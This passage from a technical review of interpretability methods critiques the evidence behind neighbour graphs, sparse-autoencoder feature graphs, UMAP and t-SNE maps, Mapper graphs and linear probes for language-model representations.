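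Previous-token heads could also create the grid as a side effect. They add some information about the previous word to each word's activation. The previous word is always a neighbour, so a word's average activation includes some information about all its neighbours. Arditi assigned random vectors to the 16 words and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, which was enough to make the grid visible.

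Suppose ten words on a ring start with random vectors of equal length, nearly at right angles to each other. Adding the average of its two neighbours' starting vectors to each word's vector gives adjacent words a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart 0.17, and all others about 0. A neighbour graph linking each word to its two nearest neighbours would then reproduce the ring perfectly, although mixing is the only process involved.

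Park and colleagues' shifts do not rule this out, because moving an activation to another word's position may only change which word the copying mechanism treats as the current one. However, mixing alone does not easily explain the timing. Arditi notes that previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many words.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that both mechanisms operate. They interleaved walks over a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the two were mixed equally, the activations contained both shapes, in directions at right angles, whereas the researchers would have expected pure copying to produce a single blend. They then transplanted the final activation from a prompt about one graph into a prompt about the other. In late layers, this raised the probability of neighbours from the first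 graph, even when the link never occurred in the receiving prompt.

The transplant is weaker evidence than it seems, because those links could have occurred in the prompt that supplied the activation. By layer 30 of 32, that activation probably contains a nearly finished prediction, which the model could have produced by copying. A better test added a general "grid minus ring" direction, computed from other prompts. This shifted predictions by 45% of the difference between the two graphs, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels did almost nothing. But the general direction was much less effective for links missing from the prompt, which suggests that the model still relies heavily on copying.

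### Using the arrangement for a new task

A model with a usable map should be able to answer questions that it can't answer by copying from the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. Each prompt contained a random walk, then examples of a rule such as "two steps down the grid", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The two words linked by such a rule are never adjacent in the walk. Accuracy reached about 40% on the four-by-four grid and was poor in most other settings. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The arrangement of the words was also less clear in the activations for the examples than in those for the walk.

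The models predicted valid neighbours when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in a user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply. Their activations reflected the graph about equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

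The result may also depend on how the prompt presents the structure. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, stated a new order of the weekdays as a rule instead of demonstrating it with a walk. In Gemma-4 31B, the arrangement of the activations at the end of the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the calendar order. At the day's own token, the activations still mainly followed the calendar order, so graphs built from different token positions in the same run could show different orders. Replacing one day's activation with another's made the model answer with the second day's successor in the new order. Smaller models kept the calendar order or, like Llama 3.1 8B, formed no clear map.

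David and Fomin also wrote prompts describing family trees of arbitrary words, stating which word was the parent of which. The activations grouped words by their level in the tree, and parent–child pairs were the farthest apart. A neighbour graph of these activations would link words on the same level and miss the parent–child links. A path through it would therefore not follow the relations stated in the prompt, even though the activations reflect them.

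## Graphs of sparse-autoencoder features

One activation encodes many things, such as the word itself, its grammatical role and the topic of the text. Two activations can be close for any of these reasons, so it is often unclear what a link between them means. Strong patterns can also hide weaker ones, as the calendar ring did in Park and colleagues' experiment with shuffled days of the week. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into separate features, from which researchers can build the graph.

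### What an SAE provides

An SAE approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Here b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is its activity level, which is 0 or positive. Training favours sums that come close to x with few active features. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features, of which only 41 are active on an average token. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active, and often have a language model write a short description.

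Input embeddings can be linked only by comparing their directions, but sparse-autoencoder features can also be linked in ways that use their activity across many texts.

### Three kinds of link

Researchers link two features if their directions are similar, if they are active on the same texts, or if one influences the other in a later layer. The usual measure of shared activity is the Jaccard index, which is the number of texts on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Suppose a feature for Paris in layer 20 is active in 40 sentences of a book, a feature for Rome in layer 21 is active in 30, and both are active in 5. At least one feature is then active in 40 + 30 − 5 = 65 sentences, so the index is 5/65, or about 0.08.

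The three kinds of link can give different results for this invented pair. Both cities are European capitals, so their directions might have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is high enough to link them in many graphs. Their Jaccard index of 0.08 is probably too low for a link based on shared activity. To test for influence, a researcher would set the Paris feature to 0 in the five shared sentences and link the features only if the Rome feature changes. The next step on a path from Paris might therefore be Rome in a graph of directions, the Eiffel Tower in a graph of shared activity, and the French language in a graph of influence.

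Whether two features count as active together also depends on the length of text considered. Features for Paris and Rome are rarely active on the same token, but may well both be active in a passage about travel. Li and colleagues counted features that were active in the same block of 256 tokens, so their links mostly reflect shared topics. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) counted features that were active on the same token, so their links connect features that describe the same word or phrase.

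The Jaccard index is low whenever one feature is much rarer than the other. If one feature is active in 10 sentences and the other is active in those 10 and 990 more, their index is only 0.01. A path built on this index will therefore tend to have few steps from a specific concept to a general one.

### Direction and shared activity

Li and colleagues tested whether features that are active together also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and clustered the features by shared activity, and separately by direction. The agreement between the two sets of clusters was 954 standard deviations above chance. But with 16,000 features, even slight agreement would be many standard deviations above chance, so this result doesn't show that the agreement is strong. The clusters are also very broad. One was most active on code and mathematics, and others on dialogue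 or scientific papers.

Individual features can depart from the pattern. Clarke and colleagues trained a probe to find the direction for number words in layer 0 of the same model. The feature closest to this direction is most active on "one", but it is rarely active with the other number features. In their graph of shared activity, the cluster of number words contains "two" to "ten" but not "one". Li and colleagues also found a weaker match between direction and shared activity in layer 0 than in layer 12.

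The days of the week show how much a path depends on the kind of link. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of eight features, one for each day and a central one linked to the others. On its own, the central feature looks like a second feature for Tuesday. Combined with a day's own feature, it marks tokens with no space before the word. A path from Monday to any other day runs through this central feature, so Tuesday is no closer to Monday than Friday is. However, a plot of the features' activity levels did put the days in calendar order.

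*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) also found the days of the week using a graph of feature directions. It linked features in Mistral 7B whose cosine similarity was above a threshold and took the connected components as clusters. The days formed a cluster only at medium thresholds. At low thresholds all the features merged into one cluster, and at high thresholds each feature was on its own.

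Features with similar directions may be parts of one concept instead of separate, related concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) linked features in Mistral 7B with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and counted how many dimensions hold 80% of the variation within each cluster. The median cluster had 1.67 times as many features as dimensions. This is only modest evidence of overlap, because even a cluster whose directions are all equally similar would have a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5. Where features overlap, several steps of a path may stay within one concept.

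### Influence between layers

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, built a graph of about 300,000 features from all the layers of GPT-2 small. They linked features in adjacent layers by how similar their activations were over 10 million tokens. Some chains of linked features repeat one concept from layer to layer. For example, a feature for panic has a close match in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But more than half of the features in each layer have no match in the adjacent layer with a correlation of 0.95 or higher.

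They also used one-sided measures, which avoid the Jaccard index's problem with rare features. A feature for Estonia in layer 2 is almost never active unless two features in layer 1 are both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for certain place names, which resembles a logical AND. However, a community of linked features does not always have a single meaning. One of theirs combined the names "Allen" and "Adams".

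To test whether such links reflect influence, Balcells and colleagues switched off the earlier feature in a sample of pairs and measured the change in the later one. On average, the change was larger for pairs with higher similarity scores. Of the four similarity measures they tried, the Jaccard index predicted the change least well. The test can miss an influence when another feature makes up for the one switched off.

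Similar direction is also a poor guide to which features affect each other, because many strong effects occur between features whose directions are not very similar. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested 262,735 combinations of three features at layer 8 of the small model Pythia-160M. Each combination had a feature present before the layer, a feature of the update that part of the layer adds, and a target feature in the layer's output. They removed the update feature and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong effects, the target's cosine similarity to both other features was below 0.7. In a less complete test on Gemma 3 4B, the share was 53.6%.

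Strong effects were still more common when similarity was high. They made up 70.2% of effects when the update feature and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% overall. This follows partly from how the SAE computes activity. Removing the update feature subtracts f × d from the activation, where f is the feature's activity level and d is its direction, and the SAE then computes the target's activity from a dot product with the result. Removal can therefore have a large effect even at modest similarity if f is large or the target normally varies little. The study is a good argument against using a cosine threshold to find influence, but not against using geometry in general.

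Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used shared activity to find candidate modules and steering to test them. They linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B when their activity across the tokens of one prompt had a correlation above 0.9. Two features that are active only on the token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, so this threshold is easier to meet than it seems. After removing features that are active on many kinds of text, they found connected components for countries, words and relations such as "capital city".

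When Deng and colleagues switched off the China component and amplified the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". Such swaps worked in 96% of cases for countries, 75% for words to be translated and 48% for verbs. Only two or three components per prompt had a large effect, and they chose components partly by that effect. Their graph therefore supplied good candidates, but a connection in the graph does not show that a group of features affects the output.

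### A biology textbook as a graph

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built two graphs from the same features, one of shared activity and one of influence. They ran the textbook *Concepts of Biology* through a Gemma 2 model and used SAEs with about 65,000 features each for layers 20 and 21.

Many of the active features concern punctuation, formatting or general phrasing. To remove them, Winnicki and colleagues compared each feature's activity on the biology book with that on two other textbooks, *World History* and *Physical Geology*. They ranked features by how characteristic they were of biology and how concentrated they were in particular subchapters, and kept the top 30,000. An automated judge then used sample sentences for each feature to check whether the described concept appeared in them, belonged to biology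 and was distinctive.

For the graph of shared activity, they counted a feature as present in a sentence if its highest activity there exceeded a threshold set for that feature. They computed the Jaccard index for each pair and linked each feature to its strongest partners. They also built versions that counted paragraphs, subchapters or whole chapters instead of sentences. To evaluate the graphs, they assigned each feature to the chapter where it was most prominent:

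| Unit of text | Link weight within chapters | Average distance within chapters ÷ between chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 81% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23% | 0.98 |

In a book with 20 equally represented chapters, random links would stay within a chapter about 5% of the time. On a map of the sentence graph, inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system each had their own region. The four subchapters on the respiratory system were concentrated in different parts of its region.

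Winnicki and colleagues state that they used the chapter divisions to filter the features, though not to build the links. This weakens the result considerably, because the filter favours features concentrated in one chapter, and such features would tend to link within that chapter whatever the model had learned. Many of the surviving features must still appear in several chapters. If each were active in only one, no sentence could contain features from two chapters, so all links would stay within chapters and the bottom row of the table would show 100% instead of 23%. The filter measured concentration by subchapter, so the same objection applies to the finer structure.

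Recovering the chapters is therefore evidence that the method produces an orderly map of the book, but only weak evidence about how the model organises biology. A stronger test would select features by comparison with the other textbooks alone. It would also use a graph of the book's words as a baseline, since words such as "lung" and "trachea" presumably cluster by chapter too.

Paths matter most for what Winnicki and colleagues call bridges, concepts that connect neighbouring topics. They illustrate bridges with a chain of linked features, with automatically written labels for the links. This example does not show how often equally plausible chains would occur by chance. The filter may also have removed some of the best bridges, because a feature that connects distant chapters is less concentrated in any one of them.

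The labels help to expose misleading links. One feature, described as "yellow", was linked to a feature for national parks, but the sentences in which both were active were mostly about Yellowstone. Someone who read only the descriptions along a path could mistake this link for a surprising association between a colour and nature reserves.

The graph of influence uses a transcoder, a network trained to approximate part of the model's computation with units that are rarely active. Each unit responds to one direction in layer 20 and adds another direction to layer 21. For a given sentence, the weight of the link from feature a to feature b is the sum of all units' contributions. A unit contributes on tokens where it, a and b are all active, and its contribution is larger if its input direction matches a and its output direction matches b.

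Winnicki and colleagues did not switch any features off, and they do not present the links as literal causes. Feature b might be active only because layer 21 inherited it from layer 20, as with the panic feature in GPT-2. The weights also leave out cases where one feature suppresses another. Because the graph covers only two layers, every path of influence has a single link.

Weights alone can suggest influence between features that never interact. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a correction that counts a link more heavily when its two features are often active together. The links then depend on the texts used, and the graph can partly show shared activity instead of influence.

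### The points depend on the SAE

The features in a graph depend on the SAE they come from, and they change with its size, design and even its random initial weights. Graphs of a model's tokens can share the same points because the vocabulary is fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B and the same data, and found that only 30% of the features recurred when they changed the initial weights. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

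This is a serious problem for paths. If each feature recurred independently with a probability of 30%, a path of four features would recur in full only 0.8% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because stable features may be linked mostly to each other.

How often features recur depends heavily on the SAE's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features recurred in SAEs with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. How crowded a feature was by near neighbours was a good predictor of whether it recurred, so some regions of a neighbour graph are likely to be more reproducible than others.

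*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) warns that a feature can have a plausible explanation without being reproducible. It also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and few of those features recurred. In the trained GPT-2, most features with a match in the next layer were stable, so chains like the one for panic may be more reliable than other paths.

The links also depend on the SAE. Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, and found that the larger SAEs had fewer and smaller clusters of features that activate together. Some SAEs allow only a fixed number of active features per token. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that each feature that becomes active in such an SAE forces another to become inactive, so two features can fail to appear together merely because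 of this limit.

Bolik and colleagues found a similar effect in SAEs without a fixed limit. When they added adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", some of the noun's features stopped activating on it, although the phrase still refers to a shovel. A link may therefore be missing from a graph of shared activity because of how the SAE divides up an activation, even when the two concepts occur together in the text.

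Before interpreting a path, a researcher can train a second SAE from a different random initialization and a third of a different size, then match features across the three by direction. Even if the exact features do not recur, a path between groups of similar features might recur.

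## Flat maps and summary graphs

A graph of 30,000 tokens is too large to inspect as a list of links, so researchers usually look at a picture of it. This can be a flat map, which gives every token a position, or a Mapper graph, which replaces groups of tokens with single nodes and links nodes whose groups overlap.

### How a graph becomes a map

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is a popular program that turns vectors into a map in two stages. It first links each point to its k nearest neighbours, using the same weights as Khatir and colleagues, so each point's weights add up to log₂ k. If a link has different weights, v and w, at its two ends, UMAP combines them into v + w − vw, so 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.8.

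In the second stage, UMAP gives every point a starting position in the plane and moves the points in many small steps. Linked points attract each other, more strongly if the link has a high weight, and randomly chosen pairs repel each other. When the movement has almost stopped, most linked points are close together.

The size of a cluster on the map is a poor guide to how varied its tokens are. With k = 15, every token's weights add up to 3.9, whether its neighbours have cosine similarities of 0.9 or 0.2. A tight group of spelling variants and a loose group of unrelated fragments can therefore cover similar areas. Long distances are even less informative. If no links join two clusters, nothing pulls them together, and the gap between them depends on the starting positions and the repulsion.

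Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two perpendicular directions in which the vectors vary most and discards the rest. Discarding directions can shrink distances but never increase them, so two points that are far apart in the picture are also far apart in the original space, while two that overlap may be far apart in a discarded direction. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. The first two components held only 6.6% of the variance, so the PCA map kept 6.6% of the average squared distance between paragraphs. The PCA map was a blur, while UMAP showed recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics.

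So did t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), an older method that also tries to keep neighbours together. De Bodt and colleagues place t-SNE, UMAP and force-directed layouts on one scale by how strongly linked points attract each other. The attraction is weakest in t-SNE, which emphasises small clusters, and stronger in UMAP, which makes clusters more compact. It is strongest in ForceAtlas2, a force-directed layout in which links act like springs and all points repel each other.

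The choice of method can determine whether a reader sees a path. One of the review's data sets contains 20,300 cells from primate brain tissue grown in a laboratory for up to 120 days. A ForceAtlas2 layout shows the cells' development as a continuous progression, while UMAP and especially t-SNE show separate clusters.

### Gaps that the vectors may not have

To draw its map, t-SNE first calculates how likely point i would be to choose point j as its neighbour:

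p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²).

Here d_ij is the distance between the two points, the sum runs over all points other than i, and σ_i sets the size of i's neighbourhood. The user controls σ_i through the perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours. The program then searches for positions on the map that give similar probabilities.

Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the map stays the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma use this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) to prove that any clustered t-SNE map could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separate. Suppose there are two clusters, with points 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart between clusters. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances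 to 10.05 and 10.20, which differ by 1.5%, but t-SNE still draws the same two clusters.

This matters for language models because distances between vectors with thousands of numbers are often nearly equal. The problem also affects some neighbour graphs. Adding a constant to every distance leaves each point's ranking of its neighbours unchanged, so an unweighted k-nearest-neighbour graph would stay the same, although a graph with a distance threshold would change.

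Hubs can also have the opposite effect and hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their mean. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the other points, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, although PCA still showed them. They repeated the experiment with RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 such points halved the map's silhouette score, which measures how well the topics are separated. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

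Distant outliers had much less effect. Adding 1,100 of them to the BBC articles did not weaken the clusters, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the other points on the map. A vocabulary's most unusual tokens could likewise end up among ordinary words.

The most serious problem for tracing paths is that a map can break up a continuous transition. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) calculated where a new point would land if all the others stayed in place. When they moved the new point in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping clusters, its position on the map did not change smoothly. t-SNE pushed points from the overlap to the edge of one cluster or the other. A word halfway between two topics may therefore appear to belong to only one of them. With a low perplexity, the map also broke into small clusters that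 did not exist in the data.

Researchers often overlook these limits. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such pictures, including 75 that used t-SNE and 31 that used UMAP. Of the 136, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Many used t-SNE or UMAP to compare the density of clusters or the distances between them, though neither method is suitable for this. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters in pictures that do not preserve them.

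Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use these methods and eight who study them. Three of the users said they chose UMAP because reviewers might criticise an alternative. The review judged only whether a method suited the task, so it measures how often researchers risk being misled, not how often they are. Its list of suitable tasks is also debatable. It includes finding outliers, partly because participants in an earlier experiment did this best with t-SNE and UMAP. But in a data set of financial transactions, Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the others, while PCA mostly kept them apart.

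### False neighbours and missing neighbours

Trustworthiness is a common measure of how many neighbours on a map are false. A point j is a false neighbour of i if it is among the k nearest points to i on the map but not in the full space. Let r(i, j) be the rank of j among the neighbours of i in the full space. For n points,

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σ (r(i, j) − k),

where the sum runs over all false neighbours of all points. T is 1 if there are none and about 0.5 for a random map.

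Trustworthiness can be high even when a map keeps none of the true nearest neighbours. Suppose a map shows 30,000 tokens, and each token's eight nearest neighbours on the map have true ranks of around 300. T(8) is then 0.99, because rank 300 is still within the closest 1% of the vocabulary. The share of true nearest neighbours that the map keeps, which de Bodt and colleagues report for k = 10, would be 0. Trustworthiness also ignores true neighbours that the map has moved far apart. Continuity counts these by exchanging the roles of the map and the full space, so it is more relevant for torn paths.

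Some errors are unavoidable on a flat map. Suppose a token has many neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. On a correct map, they would all lie within some distance r of the token and more than r from one another. A plane has room for only five such points, so a hub with hundreds of unrelated neighbours cannot have a correct position.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved a more general result. For almost all graphs with n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with log n. Graphs in which every point has the same small number of links usually need nearly as many. But the theorem is weak for graphs of ordinary size. For 30,000 points with eight links each, their formula gives a minimum of only 1.7 dimensions, so it does not rule out a flat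 map, though the simpler argument about hubs does for many token graphs.

### A public map of GPT-2's vocabulary

Corpus' *The Complete Semantic Map of GPT-2* is an interactive website that shows about 30,000 of the model's 50,257 tokens. It includes only tokens of 3 to 20 unaccented letters and merges those that differ only in capitalisation. Each token has links to the eight tokens with the most similar input embeddings, under the one-sided rule. The Louvain algorithm divided this graph into 27 communities, which the site shows in different colours.

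The largest community holds about 8,590 tokens, or 29% of the map, and appears as an orange band looping through it. It mixes fragments ("eping", "abdom"), parts of names ("rodham") and ordinary words ("binge", "kinetic"). Corpus describes it as a catch-all group of tokens without a strong connection to any theme. Louvain assigns every token to some community, so a shared colour is not evidence of a shared meaning. The loop may also be a product of the layout.

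The positions come from UMAP with 15 neighbours per token, while the links come from the graph with eight. Two tokens can therefore have a direct link and still be far apart on the map. If "suit" is linked to both "jacket" and "lawsuit", for example, UMAP can still give it only one position. It might place "suit" among the clothes and "lawsuit" on the other side of the map with the legal terms. The path from "jacket" to "lawsuit" would then look long, although it has only two links.

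Such shortcuts are probably common. In a random graph with 30,000 points and 8 to 16 links per point, most pairs are about four or five links apart. Paths between real tokens may be longer, but finding their length requires counting links in the graph rather than measuring distance on the map.

The website warns that tokens far apart on the map may be close in the full space, and it lets visitors switch between UMAP, t-SNE and PCA to see which structures remain. A group that appears in both UMAP and t-SNE could still be an artefact, because the two methods share many distortions. A group that also appears in PCA is more convincing. The site also suggests that words such as "time" and "system" have many links because many meanings meet there, but they may simply be hubs.

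### How a Mapper graph summarises the points

A Mapper graph does not give each point a position. Researchers construct it in four steps:

1. Choose a function that assigns a number to each point.
2. Divide the range of this function into overlapping intervals.
3. Cluster the points within each interval by their distances in the full space. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. Link two nodes if their clusters share at least one point.

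For the earlier example of ten decades on three quarters of a circle, the function can be a point's height, which is 0 for 1900, 1 for 1930 and −1 for 1990. The intervals can run from −1 to −0.4, from −0.6 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 1, and decades at most 0.6 apart can be clustered together.

The top interval contains one cluster, 1910 to 1950. The middle one contains two, 1900 to 1910 and 1950 to 1970, because these lie on opposite sides of the circle. The bottom one contains 1970 to 1990. The clusters share the decades 1910, 1950 and 1970, so the result is a chain of four nodes in chronological order. Other choices give very different graphs:

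| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Cluster decades up to 1.8 apart | Three nodes in a chain, with 1900 and 1960 in the same node |
| Three equal intervals without overlap | Four nodes with no links |
| Vector length instead of height | A single node |

More intervals generally give smaller nodes and more detail, and more overlap gives more links. The choice of function has the most influence because it determines which differences the graph can show. For example, all ten vectors have length 1, so using vector length as the function puts them all in one interval and loses their order.

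### Explainable Mapper

Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Mapper*, built Mapper graphs from the activations of five language models and used another language model to describe the graphs. The five models, BERT-base, BERT-tiny, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, all use the text on both sides of a word. One data set contained 4,282 prepositions labelled with their meaning in the sentence, and the other contained 27,504 words from the *CIA World Factbook*, a reference work on the world's countries.

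Their function was vector length, which they describe as a measure of how strongly a model responds to a token. For the *Factbook*, they used 50 intervals with an overlap of 30%. Clusters in the same interval share no points, and with this overlap only adjacent intervals do, so every link leads to the next interval up or down. Two groups of words with the same meaning would therefore be at least ten links apart if their vector lengths differed by ten intervals.

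Some of the graphs still separated meanings well. In a BERT model with extra training on the prepositions, the temporal and causal uses of "since" were mixed in layer 1. In layer 6 they were towards opposite ends of a path, and by layer 12 they had split into three components. In ModernBERT's last layer, "government" formed one component about public finances and another about reform and politics.

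For the possessive pronouns in layer 4, PCA put "my", "your" and "our" in one mixed region and "her", "his" and "their" in another. UMAP split the six words into five largely separate clusters. The Mapper graph showed a single component with branches for the individual words. This looks like a good compromise between the two maps, but the connections depend on the chosen overlap and clustering distance, so the graph alone does not establish that UMAP's gaps were false.

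The same caution applies to comparisons between models. BERT-base's last layer had several medium-sized components, while ModernBERT's had one large component that connected "economy" and "GDP" to words such as "tourism" and "agriculture". Yan and colleagues suggest that ModernBERT may capture broader relations between topics. But they report these results for only one setting, and a slightly larger clustering distance can merge components.

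They also tried to connect nodes that have no path between them. They had a language model rewrite one sentence containing "about" into another through 13 intermediate sentences. The activations for "about" moved from a component for approximate amounts, as in "about 20 minutes", to one for topics and then to one for causes of emotion. The sequence shows how the activation responds to those particular edits. It is not a path through the graph, and a different series of edits could pass through other components.

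### Is a stable explanation a true one?

To explain a node or path, Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the words and sentences it contained and asked what they had in common, or how they changed along the path. To test each explanation, they had a language model write five variants of each sentence, keeping the word of interest and changing another word. They kept the variants whose activations stayed close to the original node and asked for a new explanation with the same instructions. The consistency score is the cosine similarity between the two explanations after a separate model turns them into vectors.

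The score measures how stable an explanation is, not whether it is correct, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. A false explanation can still score high, because the second explanation comes from nearly the same sentences, the same instructions and usually the same model, and so may well repeat the first one's mistakes. Vague explanations have an advantage, because small changes to the sentences hardly affect them.

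Their example with "since" illustrates the problem. They describe the path in layer 6 as running from causal to temporal uses, but GPT-4o's explanation, which scored 0.8, describes a shift from temporal to causal. The graph has no direction, so GPT-4o may have started at the other end. However, explanations that describe opposite directions use almost the same words, so the score probably would not detect a real error of this kind.

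Six researchers tested the system in 90-minute sessions, using BERT-base and the *Factbook*. None had worked with Mapper graphs before. They liked the summaries, especially for paths, where gradual changes over many sentences are hard to follow. One called the explanations "mostly accurate but a bit generic", and another found that most keywords on the graph were identical. In 13 of the 26 cases, the participant had no hypothesis before reading the explanation, though the published counts for all cases add up to 27, not 26.

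In one such case, a participant could not see what "continue", "remain" and "account" had in common. GPT-4o suggested that they were verbs used in an economic context and related to ongoing states. The participant checked the sentences, found this plausible and concluded that the node represents continuity. But much of the *Factbook* has an economic context, and "account" does not obviously express continuity. The study did not include deliberately wrong explanations or random groups of words, so it is unknown how often participants would have accepted those.

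Such controls would be easy to add. The researchers could ask GPT-4o to explain paths with shuffled nodes. If those explanations scored just as high, the score would not be evidence of a real progression. A more demanding test would use new sentences. Someone who had read only the explanation would predict which end of the path each sentence is closer to, and the researchers would compare those predictions with the activations. Predictions from a vague explanation would be little better than chance, even if the explanation was stable.

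## Comparison with probing and other representation analysis

A neighbour graph is one of several methods for investigating whether a language model represents, for example, the order of the months. The methods need different information, and no single method can support all three claims: that the vectors have a structure, that the structure matches relations between concepts, and that the model uses it.

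Most of the methods can start from the same twelve vectors. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is x" once for each month and kept the activation at the last token, a vector of 2,304 numbers. A neighbour graph can then link each month to its two most similar months. Twelve months can form a single ring in 11!/2, or about 20 million, different orders, so a ring in calendar order is very unlikely to be an accident. The graph can therefore support the claim that the vectors have structure and, after a comparison with the calendar, the claim that this structure matches it, but it cannot show that the model uses the ring.

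### Reading the order with a probe

A linear probe takes the vectors and a label for each, and produces a formula that predicts the label from the vector:

ŷ = w · x + b.

To fit the formula, the researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize the sum of squared errors, then tests the formula on new examples.

Months form a cycle, but their numbers jump from 12 in December to 1 in January. If the months were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, a straight axis could explain at most 63% of the variance in their numbers. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well days, months and years lie along straight axes, and found that the result for years was generally the best predictor of a model's accuracy on questions about time. It infers that models represent months less robustly than years, but some of the difference may come from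 fitting a straight axis to a cycle.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* uses a circular probe. Month number m gets two labels, cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which put December next to January. The probe predicts both labels from an activation's position along the five directions in which the activations vary most.

Limiting the number of directions matters because a probe on the full Gemma vectors has 2,304 weights and only twelve months to fit, so it can almost certainly reproduce any order perfectly, including a random one. With one vector per month, even five directions would explain 45% of the variance in randomly ordered labels on average. Predicting a month left out of the fitting is a harder test, but there is very little data for it. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) notes that holding out one day of the week leaves only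 six examples, but still reports high accuracy for such ordered concepts in all the models it evaluated.

A probe that passes this test supports the claims of structure and match, because its labels contain the calendar order. Failure is weak evidence that the order is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that it shows only that a linear formula cannot recover the property at that point in the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

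### When the probe learns the task itself

High accuracy can also come from the probe's own training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could learn to label the embedding of "walk" as a verb without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains a second probe on these labels. The difference between the two probes is called selectivity:

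selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and most of its accuracy could come from memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets low selectivity as inconclusive, since the vectors may still encode the property.

The control task for the months would assign them a random order. If the training and test prompts both mention all twelve months, the control probe can score well by memorising, for example, that April is number 9. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which trains probes to predict how frequent a word or short word sequence is, prevents this by testing only on words and sequences that are not in the training set. Memorised labels don't help with these, but a probe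 that reads real information can still succeed. The equivalent for months is to leave every prompt about some of them out of the training set and test on those.

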